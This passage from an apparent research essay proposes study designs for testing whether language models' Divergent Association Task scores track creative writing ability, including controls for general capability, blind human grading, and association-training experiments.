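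More complete data would settle the score-level claim. Someone could run the DAT and the writing benchmarks on one set of base models, with as few related models as possible, and build the control from many benchmarks that involve no creative writing. The analysis should also control for release date, and people who don't know which model wrote each story should grade at least a sample of the stories. The set of models would need to be large, as Westfall and Yarkoni showed with simulations, and it may be easier to improve the control than to find enough unrelated models.

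Experiments would be more informative about the ability. A researcher could raise a model's DAT score by telling it how the test is scored, then ask people whether its stories improve. If they don't, a higher DAT score is not enough to make a better writer. Training offers a stronger test. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) trains models on creative association and evaluates them on the DAT, the RAT and long narratives, among other tasks. To be conclusive, such a study would also need human readers for the narratives and a comparison model given the same amount of training on something unrelated. If association training improved the stories while MMLU-Pro and other capability scores stayed the same, general capability would no longer explain the link well.
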